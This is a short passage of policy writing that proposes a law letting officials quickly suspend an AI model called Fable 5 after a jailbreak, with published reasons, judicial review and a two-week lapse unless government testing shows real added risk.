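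A legislature could pass a law that relies on experts for the facts but keeps the speed that makes executive power attractive. Under such a law, officials could still have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. They would have had to publish their reasons within three days, or give them privately to a judge if publication would help attackers. The suspension would have lapsed after two weeks unless government testers found that the jailbreak let users do something they couldn't do with weaker models. Engineers from either camp could have tested for this, and Congress would already have decided what should happen in each case.
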